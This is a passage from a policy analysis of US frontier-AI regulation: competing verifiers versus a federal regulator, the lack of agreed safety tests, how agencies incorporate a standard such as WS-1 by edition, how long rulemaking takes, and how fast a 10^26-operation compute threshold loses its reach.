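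His objection to a single government regulator is partly practical. He expects regulators to need AI to oversee AI, but governments are slow to adopt new technology. Legislatures may also fail to fund regulators. He cites the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has lacked money and modern computer systems despite bipartisan backing. The FAA's delays in reviewing ASTM's standards give his objection some support.

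He also worries about regulatory capture by lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, more than by AI companies. These groups have reasons to fear competition from AI, and with a single regulator they would know whom to lobby for restrictions. Competing bodies would be harder for any one group to control, and could try different methods of testing and auditing.

If certifiers compete, developers could flock to the most lenient one. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. The threat is less convincing if a few certifiers cover all the leading developers, because the commission might hesitate to expose several of them to lawsuits at once. Revocation may also come too late if the commission discovers the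 negligence only after a catastrophe.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, defends a version of this idea. The law would set one broad goal, that companies adequately mitigate catastrophic risk, and licensed verifiers would compete to find good ways of checking whether companies meet it. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act, a bill along these lines, in a July 2026 statement. It argued that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place would not work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law (Fathom, 2026). Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, so his support for the idea and Fathom's should not count as independent.

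Fathom's objection is strong against a statute that prescribes a particular test but much weaker against ARI's plan, in which the regulator would revise its standards regularly and developers would propose their own tests. Ball's doubts about the government's staff and budget are the more serious problem for ARI, because its plan depends on federal examiners from the first day.

ARI objects to relying on verifiers mainly because no healthy market for them exists and one may never develop. It also opposes legal protection for developers who pass an examination. A mandatory scheme would not need to offer that protection, but Ball's scheme is voluntary and the protection is the main reason to join, so a compromise with him is difficult.

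A verifier may be reluctant to fail a developer that provides most of its income. ARI proposes routing fees through a fund run by the regulator and capping the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from any one developer. With only five developers, a verifier that did no other work would have to get at least 20% of its income from one of them, so the cap could not be very strict.

The small number of developers also weakens the case for private verifiers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that governments usually certify private assessors when there is too much work for officials. With roughly five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent. ARI similarly expects the government to need help because of the volume of work rather than a lack of competence.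 This argues for starting with government examiners, provided Congress funds enough of them, and licensing private ones if the number of developers and models outgrows the government's capacity.

### The tests that everyone is relying on

Whoever checks compliance will need a standard to check it against. Khan examined a blueprint for federal legislation that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026 and found that its most important requirements relied on methods that did not yet exist. There was no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Even for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, there were no agreed methods for evaluating what a model could do. There were also few qualified auditors and no common standards for them to use.

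Companies and governments test models for these dangers, but Khan found no agreement on which tests to use or what result should count as acceptable. Without that agreement, two competent examiners could test the same model and reach different conclusions, and a developer could dispute the one it disliked.

The blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models, develop these methods. CAISI would work with the developers and use measurements they supplied. Khan considers this the most durable source of influence in the plan. Even if a law is neutral on its face, developers who effectively design the benchmarks also decide what counts as dangerous.

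This problem would affect both ARI's regulator and Fathom's verifiers. Even if ARI's proposal kept developers from writing the federal standards, the only available tests could still come from their laboratories. Competing verifiers might produce more tests, but the government would need some way to tell whether a new test was better or merely easier to pass. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have them validated independently and keep the final say over their content.

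Khan thinks Congress could quickly adopt rules on transparency reports and whistleblower protection, because existing laws and company documents provide models for both. Requirements that depend on test results are harder to schedule. If Congress overrode state AI laws before the federal tests were ready, there could be a period when neither the states nor the federal government had working rules.

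CAISI would also have to hire people who can design the tests, and most of them have worked at frontier developers. Some will probably want to go back. Khan therefore calls for rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff move between CAISI and the companies, neither of which the blueprint mentions.

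## Citing a standard by edition so that it binds

Once a standards body has finished a document such as WS-1, a US agency can make it binding by citing it in a rule. Normally an agency must print its rules in the Federal Register before it can enforce them against people who had no other notice of them. Under section 552(a) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, a cited document counts as printed there if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves the citation. Part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out how an agency gets that approval.

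The Director's office checks only whether a regulator has followed the procedure for citing a standard. When it revised part 51, the Office of the Federal Register (2014) described itself as a procedural agency without the expertise to tell regulators how to reach their decisions. It also leaves the choice of edition to them. A regulator therefore can't take the Director's approval as evidence that it chose a good standard.

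### Which documents an agency may cite

Part 51 covers published data, criteria, standards, specifications and similar material, but not anything that has already appeared in the Federal Register or the U.S. Code. The Director also presumes that an agency's own publications are unsuitable, because otherwise the official rulebook could become an index of documents kept elsewhere. There are exceptions. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference Handbook* (2023) reproduces an FAA rule for aviation mechanics' schools that cites the FAA's own certification standards, dated 1 November 2021. But a regulator that wrote its own AI standards, as ARI proposes, would normally have to print them in full in its regulations.

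Butturini and Konieczny-Kells (2024), in *Incorporation by Reference*, note that an agency may adopt all of a standard, parts of it or a modified version. The federal rule on small baby cribs, for example, requires manufacturers to comply with ASTM F406–22 but excludes two groups of its clauses. An AI regulator could likewise adopt a mostly sound standard but exclude one weak test.

Many tests of AI models consist of software and a set of questions, which fit the procedure less well than a printed document does. The Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018), since replaced by the 2023 edition, allowed the Director to approve open-source code with a clearly identified version, but not a finished application. It required a date for web pages and excluded third-party websites and sites that generate their content dynamically. An agency could therefore have cited a fixed release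 of a test's code, but not a public leaderboard that changes every week.

Tests with secret questions are harder to cite. A test for knowledge of biological weapons loses much of its value if developers can train on the questions, and some of the questions may be dangerous to publish. Yet the agency has to file a copy of the cited material and let the public inspect it. The agency could probably cite the published method and keep the questions secret, but it would then have to describe the questions well enough for developers to know what they must pass.

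Standards also cite other standards. The Director's approval covers only the document that the rule names, and the office does not check what that document cites. If WS-1 required developers to encrypt weights according to another body's standard, the regulator would have to cite that standard and its edition separately, or it would be unclear which edition applied.

### What "reasonably available" means

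Neither the statute nor part 51 defines "reasonably available." Petitioners asked the office to define it as free online. The office took public comments on the idea in 2012, then refused. It argued that any definition would be either too broad to mean much or too narrow to suit every case. It also said that it lacked the power to require free access, and that requiring it could push agencies to write their own standards when a 1995 statute directs them to prefer consensus standards.

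The office also declined to define the "class of persons affected," though it suggested the phrase could mean only those who must comply. For frontier AI, that would be roughly five wealthy companies. Researchers, journalists and members of the public who want to check those companies' conduct would have no clear right to read the standard.

Since the 2014 revision, an agency has had to explain how people can obtain each cited document and summarise its contents. The agency and the Director's office must each hold a copy that anyone can inspect. The 2018 handbook warned that free read-only access may not be enough once a rule is final, because companies must be able to use the text as well as read it.

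### From proposed rule to binding text

The agency and the Director follow these steps:

1. **Proposed rule.** The agency summarises the standard and explains how to obtain it. The Director gives no formal approval yet, partly because the agency may choose a different standard after reading the comments.
2. **Request.** At least 20 working days before submitting the final rule for publication, the agency sends the Director a letter, the draft rule and a copy of the standard.
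3. **Decision.** The Director must answer within 20 working days of receiving a complete request, under the eCFR's *When will the Director approve a publication?* (2014). The 2018 handbook ruled out expedited or emergency review, so an agency in a hurry may do better to print a short requirement in the rule itself.
4. **Final rule.** The agency publishes the rule, and the approval takes effect on the same day as the rule does.

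The rule's text must use the words "incorporated by reference" and make clear that the standard is a requirement. It must also give the standard's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and tell readers where they can inspect and obtain a copy. The Office of the Federal Register's *What IBR Language Is Required in My Document?* adds that the identifying details must exactly match the standard's front matter. The agency must give the date even when the identification number contains a year, so a citation to ASTM D4809-13 must also include its approval date, 1 May 2013.

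This is fussy, but it lets a reader find the exact text that binds. Citing a document without the Director's approval does not incorporate it, even if the rule appears in the Federal Register. Each approval covers only one version of a standard in one section of the regulations.

Section 51.1(f) limits the approval to the named edition, so companies remain bound by the uncorrected text even if the publisher corrects a mistake the day after the rule takes effect.

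To adopt a new edition, the agency must announce the change in the Federal Register, amend its regulations, file a copy of the new text and notify the Director in writing. It must also notify the Director when it removes a citation. If a rule containing a citation never takes effect, the agency must report that within five working days.

This procedure does not require agencies to review old citations. The Director's office tried to force such reviews between 1979 and 1982 by approving citations for only a year at a time, but stopped because annual review was impractical. The office cannot amend another agency's rules, so it could do little about an expired approval except add a note. One commenter on the 2014 revision said that two-thirds of the cited standards dated from 1995 or earlier.

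Part of the reason is the amount of work. Over 60 years the Coast Guard has cited almost 600 standards in more than 3,000 places, about five for each standard, according to Butturini and Konieczny-Kells. The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, handles updates in batches. Its *2025 IBR Standards Update Fact Sheet* (2025) describes one rule that adopted more than 35 new or updated standards. An AI regulator would start with only a few standards, so it could realistically review every citation on a fixed schedule.

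### Whether a private body can decide what binds

Part 51 applies to agencies, not to Congress, so a statute could make a dynamic reference to WS-1. The main legal objection is that this would let a private body make law.

The objection goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form," because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would bind. Congress then rewrote the scheme so that boards of coal companies could propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

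In a long dispute over Amtrak, the US passenger railway, the self-interested body belonged to the government. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write joint performance standards on matters such as delays caused by the freight railways that host Amtrak's trains. If the two disagreed, an arbitrator could impose Amtrak's preferred version. The freight railways sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress could not give a private corporation regulatory power. The Supreme Court vacated that decision because Amtrak counts as a governmental entity for this purpose, as Justia's *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015) reports.

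The freight railways won again on other grounds when the D.C. Circuit (2016) held that the statute violated due process by letting an economically self-interested body regulate its competitors. The court also found a fault in how the arbitrator would be appointed. In 2018 it decided that removing the arbitration clause was enough to save the rest of the statute, because without an arbitrator no standard could take effect unless a neutral federal agency agreed to it (Justia, *Association of American Railroads v. DOT*, 2018).

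The most recent of these cases, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, concerns a charge on telephone companies that pays for service in rural and low-income areas. A private nonprofit estimates the programme's costs and revenue each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the charge. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures. The Supreme Court (2025) upheld the arrangement. It was enough that the nonprofit's recommendations could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given."

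Two other parts of the decision would help drafters of an AI statute. The Court allowed Congress to describe the subsidised service as an "evolving level" for the FCC to redefine from time to time, because Congress had fixed the criteria that any definition must meet. It also rejected a lower court's theory that a broad grant of power to an agency and reliance on a private body could be unconstitutional in combination even if each was constitutional alone. A regime for frontier AI would probably combine the two, with a general duty in the statute and a privately written standard for how to meet it.

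A static reference clearly fits these decisions, because the regulator approves each text before it binds anyone. A dynamic reference is much riskier. If the largest developers dominated the body that wrote WS-1 and each new revision automatically bound their smaller rivals, the arrangement would closely resemble the one in *Carter Coal*. The government's initial approval of the dynamic reference and its power to repeal it at any time are a weak defense, because the government would have approved an author without seeing the text of later revisions. I find no holding on that defense in these cases, none of which involved a dynamic reference to a technical standard.

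An intermediate design would make a new revision binding after, say, 60 days unless the regulator objected. The FCC's rules similarly treat a published charge as approved after 14 days, but the Court stressed that the FCC reviews the figures and sets the charge before that period begins. A drafter who wants to be legally safe should therefore require the regulator to approve each revision expressly. This is only a legal minimum, because a regulator could satisfy *Consumers' Research* by approving every revision without reading it, which would not protect anyone.

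### State AI laws that cite the latest version

Several states' AI laws make dynamic references to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published version 1.0 in January 2023.

| State law | What it cites | Effect of following it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | The "latest version" of the framework, among other options | Helps to show that a company's risk programme is reasonable, and can support a defence |
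| Texas HB 149 (2025) | The "most recent version" of NIST's companion profile for generative AI, among other options | Can support a defence for a company that finds its own violation |
| Montana SB 212 (2025) | The "latest version" of the framework, among other options | Guides the risk policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure |

None of these laws names version 1.0. The objection from *Carter Coal* is weaker here because NIST is a public agency with no competitors to burden. But the states have still let NIST change what their statutes mean. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If NIST did so, the benchmark in Colorado's act would change without a vote by the state's legislature.

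The harm would be limited, since these laws treat the framework as evidence or a defence and accept alternatives to it. The framework is also general advice, so a new version is unlikely to put a compliant company suddenly in breach. A new edition of WS-1 could do so if the law referred to it dynamically, because WS-1 sets exact figures and compulsory tests.

### Whether people can read the law for free

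Standards bodies usually claim copyright in their documents, and many sell them. When a government makes such a document binding, people may have to pay to read the law. Commenters on the 2014 revision of part 51 compared this charge to a poll tax, and argued that nobody can criticise a rule without knowing what it requires. One said the cited material can cost several thousand dollars a year.

US courts have moved towards free access without abolishing the copyright. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), the Fifth Circuit held that a man could post the building codes of two Texas towns online, although a private body had written them. The Office of the Federal Register concluded in 2014 that this decision had not ended copyright protection for standards cited in federal rules.

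ASTM and two other standards bodies later sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts such standards online. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the nonprofit, holding that free, non-commercial posting of standards that governments have incorporated into law is fair use, which US law allows without the copyright owner's permission. The court did not decide whether the standards had lost their copyright. In October 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania also declined to order UpCodes, a commercial website, to take down ASTM standards while a similar case continued.

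The D.C. Circuit found little evidence that free copies had hurt sales. One reason was that publishers kept updating their standards while regulators went on citing old editions, so the free copies were often out of date. A regulator that kept its citations current would weaken that argument, because the free copy would be the edition customers wanted to buy.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result on different grounds. Public.Resource.Org and another group had asked the European Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. In case C-588/21 P, decided in March 2024, the Court held that the standards formed part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them. It did not rule on whether copyright protected them.

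Congressional supporters of the standards bodies reintroduced the Pro Codes Act in 2025. The bill would preserve copyright in a cited standard if the publisher lets the public read it online for free. This would give ordinary readers much of what they want, but the publisher could still stop a researcher from copying the text into a searchable database or using software to compare editions.

Standards bodies reply that somebody has to pay for the work. In comments on the 2014 revision, their supporters said that sales fund staff, research and training. They added that corporate sponsorship might lead the standards to favour the sponsors, and that government funding might make them political. Another commenter expected little lasting damage, since businesses would still buy copies that they could print and annotate.

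The funding argument is reasonable for a standard with thousands of buyers, but weak for frontier AI. A body that sold WS-1 to five developers would earn little at any normal price, so it would need other funding. Membership fees from those developers would give them more influence over the text. A legislature could instead pay for the drafting and require free publication in return. This would probably cost little compared with examining the developers, and it would settle the copyright question before anyone had to sue.

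### A model clause for WS-1

The following clause would make WS-1 Revision A binding. The section numbers, date and publisher are invented, and a real rule would use the Director's standard wording and full contact details.

> **§ 900.12 Showing that model weights are secure**
>
> (a) A frontier developer must show that it meets § 900.11 by complying with WS-1 Revision A, or by using another method that the Agency has accepted in writing.
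>
> (b) WS-1, *Protection of Model Weights*, Revision A, dated 1 March 2027, published by the Model Security Standards Board, is incorporated by reference into this section. The Director of the Federal Register has approved this incorporation under 5 U.S.C. 552(a) and 1 CFR part 51.
>
> (c) A correction to Revision A, or a later revision of WS-1, does not bind a developer until the Agency amends paragraph (b).
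>
> (d) Where Revision A refers to another document, a developer must follow that document only if paragraph (b) lists it by edition.
>
> (e) Anyone may read Revision A for free on the Agency's website, inspect it at the Agency or the National Archives, or obtain a copy from the publisher.

Paragraph (c) repeats section 51.1(f), but it means a developer's engineers don't need to know that section. Paragraph (d) deals with the standards that WS-1 cites. If one of them is essential, the regulator must add it to paragraph (b) and get approval for it too.

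Suppose the drafter had written only "a frontier developer must comply with WS-1," without naming an edition. The Director should refuse to approve that wording in a federal rule, but the Director doesn't review statutes, state regulations or contracts. If Revision A required traffic limits under which the weights would take at least 60 days to leave the servers, and Revision B raised that minimum to 90, a developer whose weights would take 70 days would comply with Revision A but violate Revision B.

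| Wording | Text that binds after Revision B appears | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| "WS-1 Revision A, dated 1 March 2027" | Revision A | The regulator, by amending the rule |
| "The latest version of WS-1" | Revision B, from the day it appears | The standards body |
| "WS-1" | Revision A or Revision B | A court, after a dispute has begun |

If the rule didn't name an edition, the developer would argue that the drafter meant the text that existed when the rule took effect, and the regulator would argue that the drafter meant the current one. If Revision B had lowered the figure to 45 days, they might well swap arguments. Either way, the developer could say it had no fair warning of what the law required, and a court might refuse to uphold a fine even after a serious theft.

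Before amending the rule, the regulator could also use paragraph (a) to accept Revision B in writing as another method. Developers that preferred the new edition could then start using it at once. To make Revision B compulsory for the rest, the regulator would have to amend paragraph (b).

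## Revising a requirement after public comment, and how long that takes

The regulator would normally amend paragraph (b) through notice and comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones before the rule becomes binding. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires this for most rules, including most changes to existing ones. The act's only fixed wait is the 30 days between a final rule's publication and its effective date, but the whole process often takes years.

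### From trigger to court challenge

An accident, an order from Congress or, for WS-1, the publication of Revision B can prompt a revision. The agency's staff then draft the change and estimate its costs and benefits. If Revision B tightened the traffic limit from 60 days to 90, the developers could estimate the cost of slower connections fairly precisely. The benefit would be much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many thefts the extra 30 days would prevent.

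Congress and presidents have added many other requirements, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* describes. Officials told GAO in 2009 that complying with two older statutes generally took the most resources. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to study the effect on small businesses, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to get approval before they collect information. The Regulatory Flexibility Act should cause little trouble for a rule that covers about five wealthy companies.

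The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules before agencies publish them, usually once as a proposal and once as a final rule. A formal review typically takes 60 days but can take 120 or more, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*. Agencies also spend time beforehand trying to anticipate OIRA's objections. OIRA's reviews often changed the draft rules that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined.

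Next, the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register and invites comments, often for 30 to 60 days. It must then answer significant comments, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were right. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to answer a significant comment asking whether the rule would still make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out.

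An agency can change a proposed rule after reading the comments, but courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If an AI regulator proposed a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and concluded a year later that 10<sup>24</sup> was right, it might have to issue a new proposal and take comments again. It could reduce that risk by proposing a range of thresholds and asking for comments on the whole range.

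The final rule takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major rule, so that Congress has time to consider blocking it. Opponents can then sue, and for an FAA rule they normally have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The rule stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

### The ADS-B rule from proposal to compliance

The FAA's original rule on ADS-B Out went through these stages over more than a decade. In 2003 Congress told the government to plan a modern air traffic system, and the FAA chose ADS-B Out position broadcasts as a central part of it.

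| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2007 | The FAA publishes the proposed rule |
| 3 March 2008 | The comment period closes, after a two-month extension |
| 26 September 2008 | An advisory committee delivers its recommendations on the proposal |
| 2 October 2008 | The FAA reopens comments for a month so that the public can respond to the committee |
| 28 May 2010 | The FAA publishes the final rule |
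| 11 August 2010 | The rule takes effect |
| 1 January 2020 | Aircraft in the covered airspace must comply |

Almost 32 months passed between the proposal and the final rule. The public could comment for about six of those months. Most of the rest went to the committee's work, the FAA's analysis and drafting answers to the comments, so a shorter comment period would have saved little time.

The FAA first proposed that the reported position be accurate to within 30 metres. After the public comments and the committee's advice, it loosened the limit to the present one of about 93 metres. Owners had more than nine years to install the equipment.

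### How long revisions usually take

The ADS-B rule was not unusually slow. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) examined 76 significant FAA rules from fiscal years 1995 to 2000. The FAA completed 29 of them in that period, taking a median of about two and a half years from formal start to final rule. Six of the 29 took ten years or more. After the comment period closed, the FAA typically took another 15 months, a pace similar to that of four other agencies.

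These figures leave out the wait before the FAA formally began work on a rule. It started within six months on about 60% of the rules that Congress had ordered, but took at least five years to start on another quarter of them and on a third of those that the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended. GAO's sample was small, with 20 orders from Congress and 12 recommendations from the board.

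Studies of other agencies give quite different averages:

- Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years from their first listing in the government's regulatory agenda, as Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports. The EPA took almost four. Rules that began with an advance notice, an extra round of comment before the proposal, took more than four years on average.
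- GAO found an average of about four years for 16 rules that it studied closely in 2009. The fastest took about one year and the slowest nearly 14.
- The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* reports a median of 13 months and argues that long delays are a problem of particular agencies. Its figure includes some rules that agencies issued instantly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued only four rules in the period, and they took a decade on average.

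Estimates of how long revision takes differ partly because they use different starting points. The FAA's rewrite of Part 23 took nine months from proposal to final rule, but nine years from the start of the review. Cato is probably right that there is no single federal pace, but a new AI regulator could be as slow as the workplace safety regulator. Cato attributes the slow pace there to strong industry resistance to almost all of its rules, and rules that could delay the release of a frontier model would probably meet the same resistance.

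Deadlines have not solved the problem of slow rulemaking. In 1996 Congress gave the FAA 16 months to finish a rule after comments closed, and by 2001 the agency had missed the deadline for more than half of its projects. The FAA reorganised its rulemaking in 1998 and set itself 450 days to produce a proposal. The share of projects that met this target fell from 47% in the three years before the reorganisation to 19% in the three years after. GAO blamed shifting priorities, policy disputes left unresolved until late in the process, several layers of internal review and staff who were unsure of their roles.

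Those figures are 25 years old, and today's AI tools could help an agency draft rules and sort comments much faster. They would do less to reduce delays caused by managers who keep changing their priorities. Suppose a well-staffed regulator took three months to draft a revision, two for each of two White House reviews, two for comments, three to answer them and one before the rule took effect, and nothing went wrong. It would finish in 13 months, the same as Cato's median.

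### Lawful ways to go faster

An agency may skip the proposal if it has "good cause" to find that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must explain the finding in the rule. Agencies use such exceptions to speed up rulemaking, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012).

For changes that nobody is likely to oppose, an agency can issue a direct final rule. It publishes the final text with a future effective date and withdraws the rule if anyone files an adverse comment. This procedure would suit correcting a misprint in WS-1 but not setting a stricter traffic limit, because a single developer could stop the rule by filing an adverse comment and force the regulator to begin an ordinary revision.

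An agency that issues an interim final rule makes it binding first and takes public comments afterwards. It is then supposed to consider the comments and confirm or change the rule. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules that had begun as interim final rules, because the agencies had given the required notice and chance to comment before issuing the final versions. An agency still needs good cause, or permission from Congress, to make a rule binding before it has considered any comments.

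Courts read the exception narrowly, but the D.C. Circuit accepted it in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004). The case concerned rules that let the FAA revoke the licences of pilots whom another agency considered a security threat. The government had issued the rules without notice after the attacks of September 2001, and the court agreed that waiting for comments could have put the public at risk.

The same court rejected the EPA's use of the exception in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012). The manufacturer Navistar was about to run out of the credits it needed to sell engines that exceeded a pollution limit, so the EPA issued an interim rule that let it keep selling them if it paid a penalty. The court found no emergency, since the rule mainly rescued one company from its own choices. Two years later, in *Sorenson Communications v. FCC*, the court rejected the FCC's claim that a telephone fund was about to run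 short of money, because the agency had offered too little evidence.

These decisions suggest that an AI regulator could use the good cause exception to skip public comment when it had specific evidence of an imminent danger, such as a newly discovered way to make a released model help with a biological weapon. The general argument that AI moves fast would probably fail, because it would exempt every rule the agency wrote from public comment. Congress can avoid the dispute by expressly allowing interim rules for certain kinds of update and requiring those rules to expire if the regulator doesn't finish the comment process.

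### What comment adds

In the ADS-B case, comments helped correct a requirement before owners had paid to meet it. An agency that makes a requirement binding before taking comments can correct the text later, but it can't refund what companies have already spent on equipment. New technical documents are also likely to contain errors, as even RTCA's specialists found with DO-260C.

Public comment also lets outsiders challenge claims that developers would otherwise make to the regulator in private. Frontier developers will talk to their regulator whether or not it consults the public, since they have most of the relevant data. If a developer claims in a public docket that a safeguard is impractical, an independent researcher can point out that a competitor already uses it. Without the docket, the regulator may hear only the developer's claim. This benefit would be smaller for a test whose questions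 must stay secret.

Whether a revision should wait for public comment depends on the harm a mistake could do. A regulator can require developers to report more information before it has received comments, because it can drop the requirement later with little harm done. It should complete the full comment procedure before letting developers remove a safeguard, since removing it could cause harm before the comments arrive.

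### The deregulatory orders of 2025 and 2026

President Trump has made it harder for agencies to add requirements and easier to remove them. Executive Order 14192, of 31 January 2025, requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes or issues a new one, unless a law prevents this. It also required the total cost of new regulations, net of savings from repeals, to be significantly below zero in fiscal year 2025. For later years, including 2026, the White House budget director sets a limit for each agency.

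An agency can still update a safety standard under the order, but the order affects some updates more than others. The FAA's 2023 amendment let manufacturers use a new edition while keeping the old one, so it imposed no costs. Making Revision B of WS-1 compulsory would add costs, and the regulator might have to find savings elsewhere, but a new AI agency would have few old rules to repeal. The order exempts rules that concern national security functions. This exemption might cover rules on weight security or tests for weapons knowledge, but an agency could not be sure that it covered every AI rule.

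Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, extended White House review to most independent agencies, so Congress can no longer assume that an independent AI regulator would be exempt from it. In a memorandum of 9 April 2025, the president directed agencies to repeal regulations they consider unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, and to do so without notice and comment where the good cause exception allows.

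Courts can still review such repeals. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the government had not given adequate reasons for cancelling a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency that removes a safety rule has to justify the change much as it would a new rule.

A statute would remove most of the conflict if it required the regulator to update its standards by set dates and exempted those updates from offsetting repeals. If the statute only allowed updates, the regulator's ability to make them might depend on the current president's policy.

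### A compute threshold on the same clock

The pace of rulemaking matters most for numbers that go out of date quickly. The most common such number in frontier AI law is a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute. Better algorithms and data let developers get the same results with less compute, so a later model below the threshold may match an earlier one above it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and related each model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

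*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *e*<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>. The estimated values, 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, give a factor of about six.

The FAA's rules take a median of two and a half years. If the number of operations needed for the same work falls sixfold each year, it falls by a factor of 6<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 88, over that period. Work that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the regulator began would then need about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

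| Length of the revision | Compute needed at the end to match what 10<sup>26</sup> achieved at the start |
|---|---|
| 13 months (Cato's median) | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2.5 years (the FAA's median) | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 4 years (GAO's average for 16 rules) | 7.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

These numbers are much less certain than they look. They assume that efficiency improves at a constant rate and by the same factor at every scale of training. They also depend on *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Those families gave annual gains of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Over two and a half years, no gain would leave the threshold as effective as when it was set, while a fiftyfold annual gain would reduce the equivalent compute to about 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

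The assumption about scale may make the table too pessimistic. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help large training runs more than small ones. A developer with only 10<sup>24</sup> operations might therefore get less than the full 88-fold benefit.

Other assumptions may err in the opposite direction. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's output and can need less compute of their own. Progress has also accelerated since their study. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with AI research. The sixfold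 rate is therefore a reasonable planning figure, but a regulator should not treat it as exact.

### Most new Claude models fall below the threshold

Anthropic has since provided more direct evidence. On 4 December, its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records.

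Counting more stages of training would not bring these models over the threshold. backslashN (2026) states in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure already includes the later stages, in which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills. However, the claim is only about most models, and a commenter there thought that Anthropic's largest models had probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>.

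The effect of a compute threshold depends on whether a law applies it to companies or to models. If the law uses it to identify companies, a developer that trains one very large model is covered, and Anthropic probably would be. If the duties apply only to models above the threshold, the same company could release a frontier model that is exempt. A bill can do both. ARI would cover a developer that has trained a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, but its standards would apply to "covered AI models." Unless the final text defined those models more broadly, many of Anthropic's 2026 models could be exempt.

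Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs for large developers, lower than the 10<sup>26</sup> it called a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible than one that would burden only rivals, but outsiders can't easily check his claim while developers keep their compute figures secret.

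At a sixfold annual gain, developers would use up a tenfold cut in about 15 months, probably before the regulator could finish the next ordinary revision.

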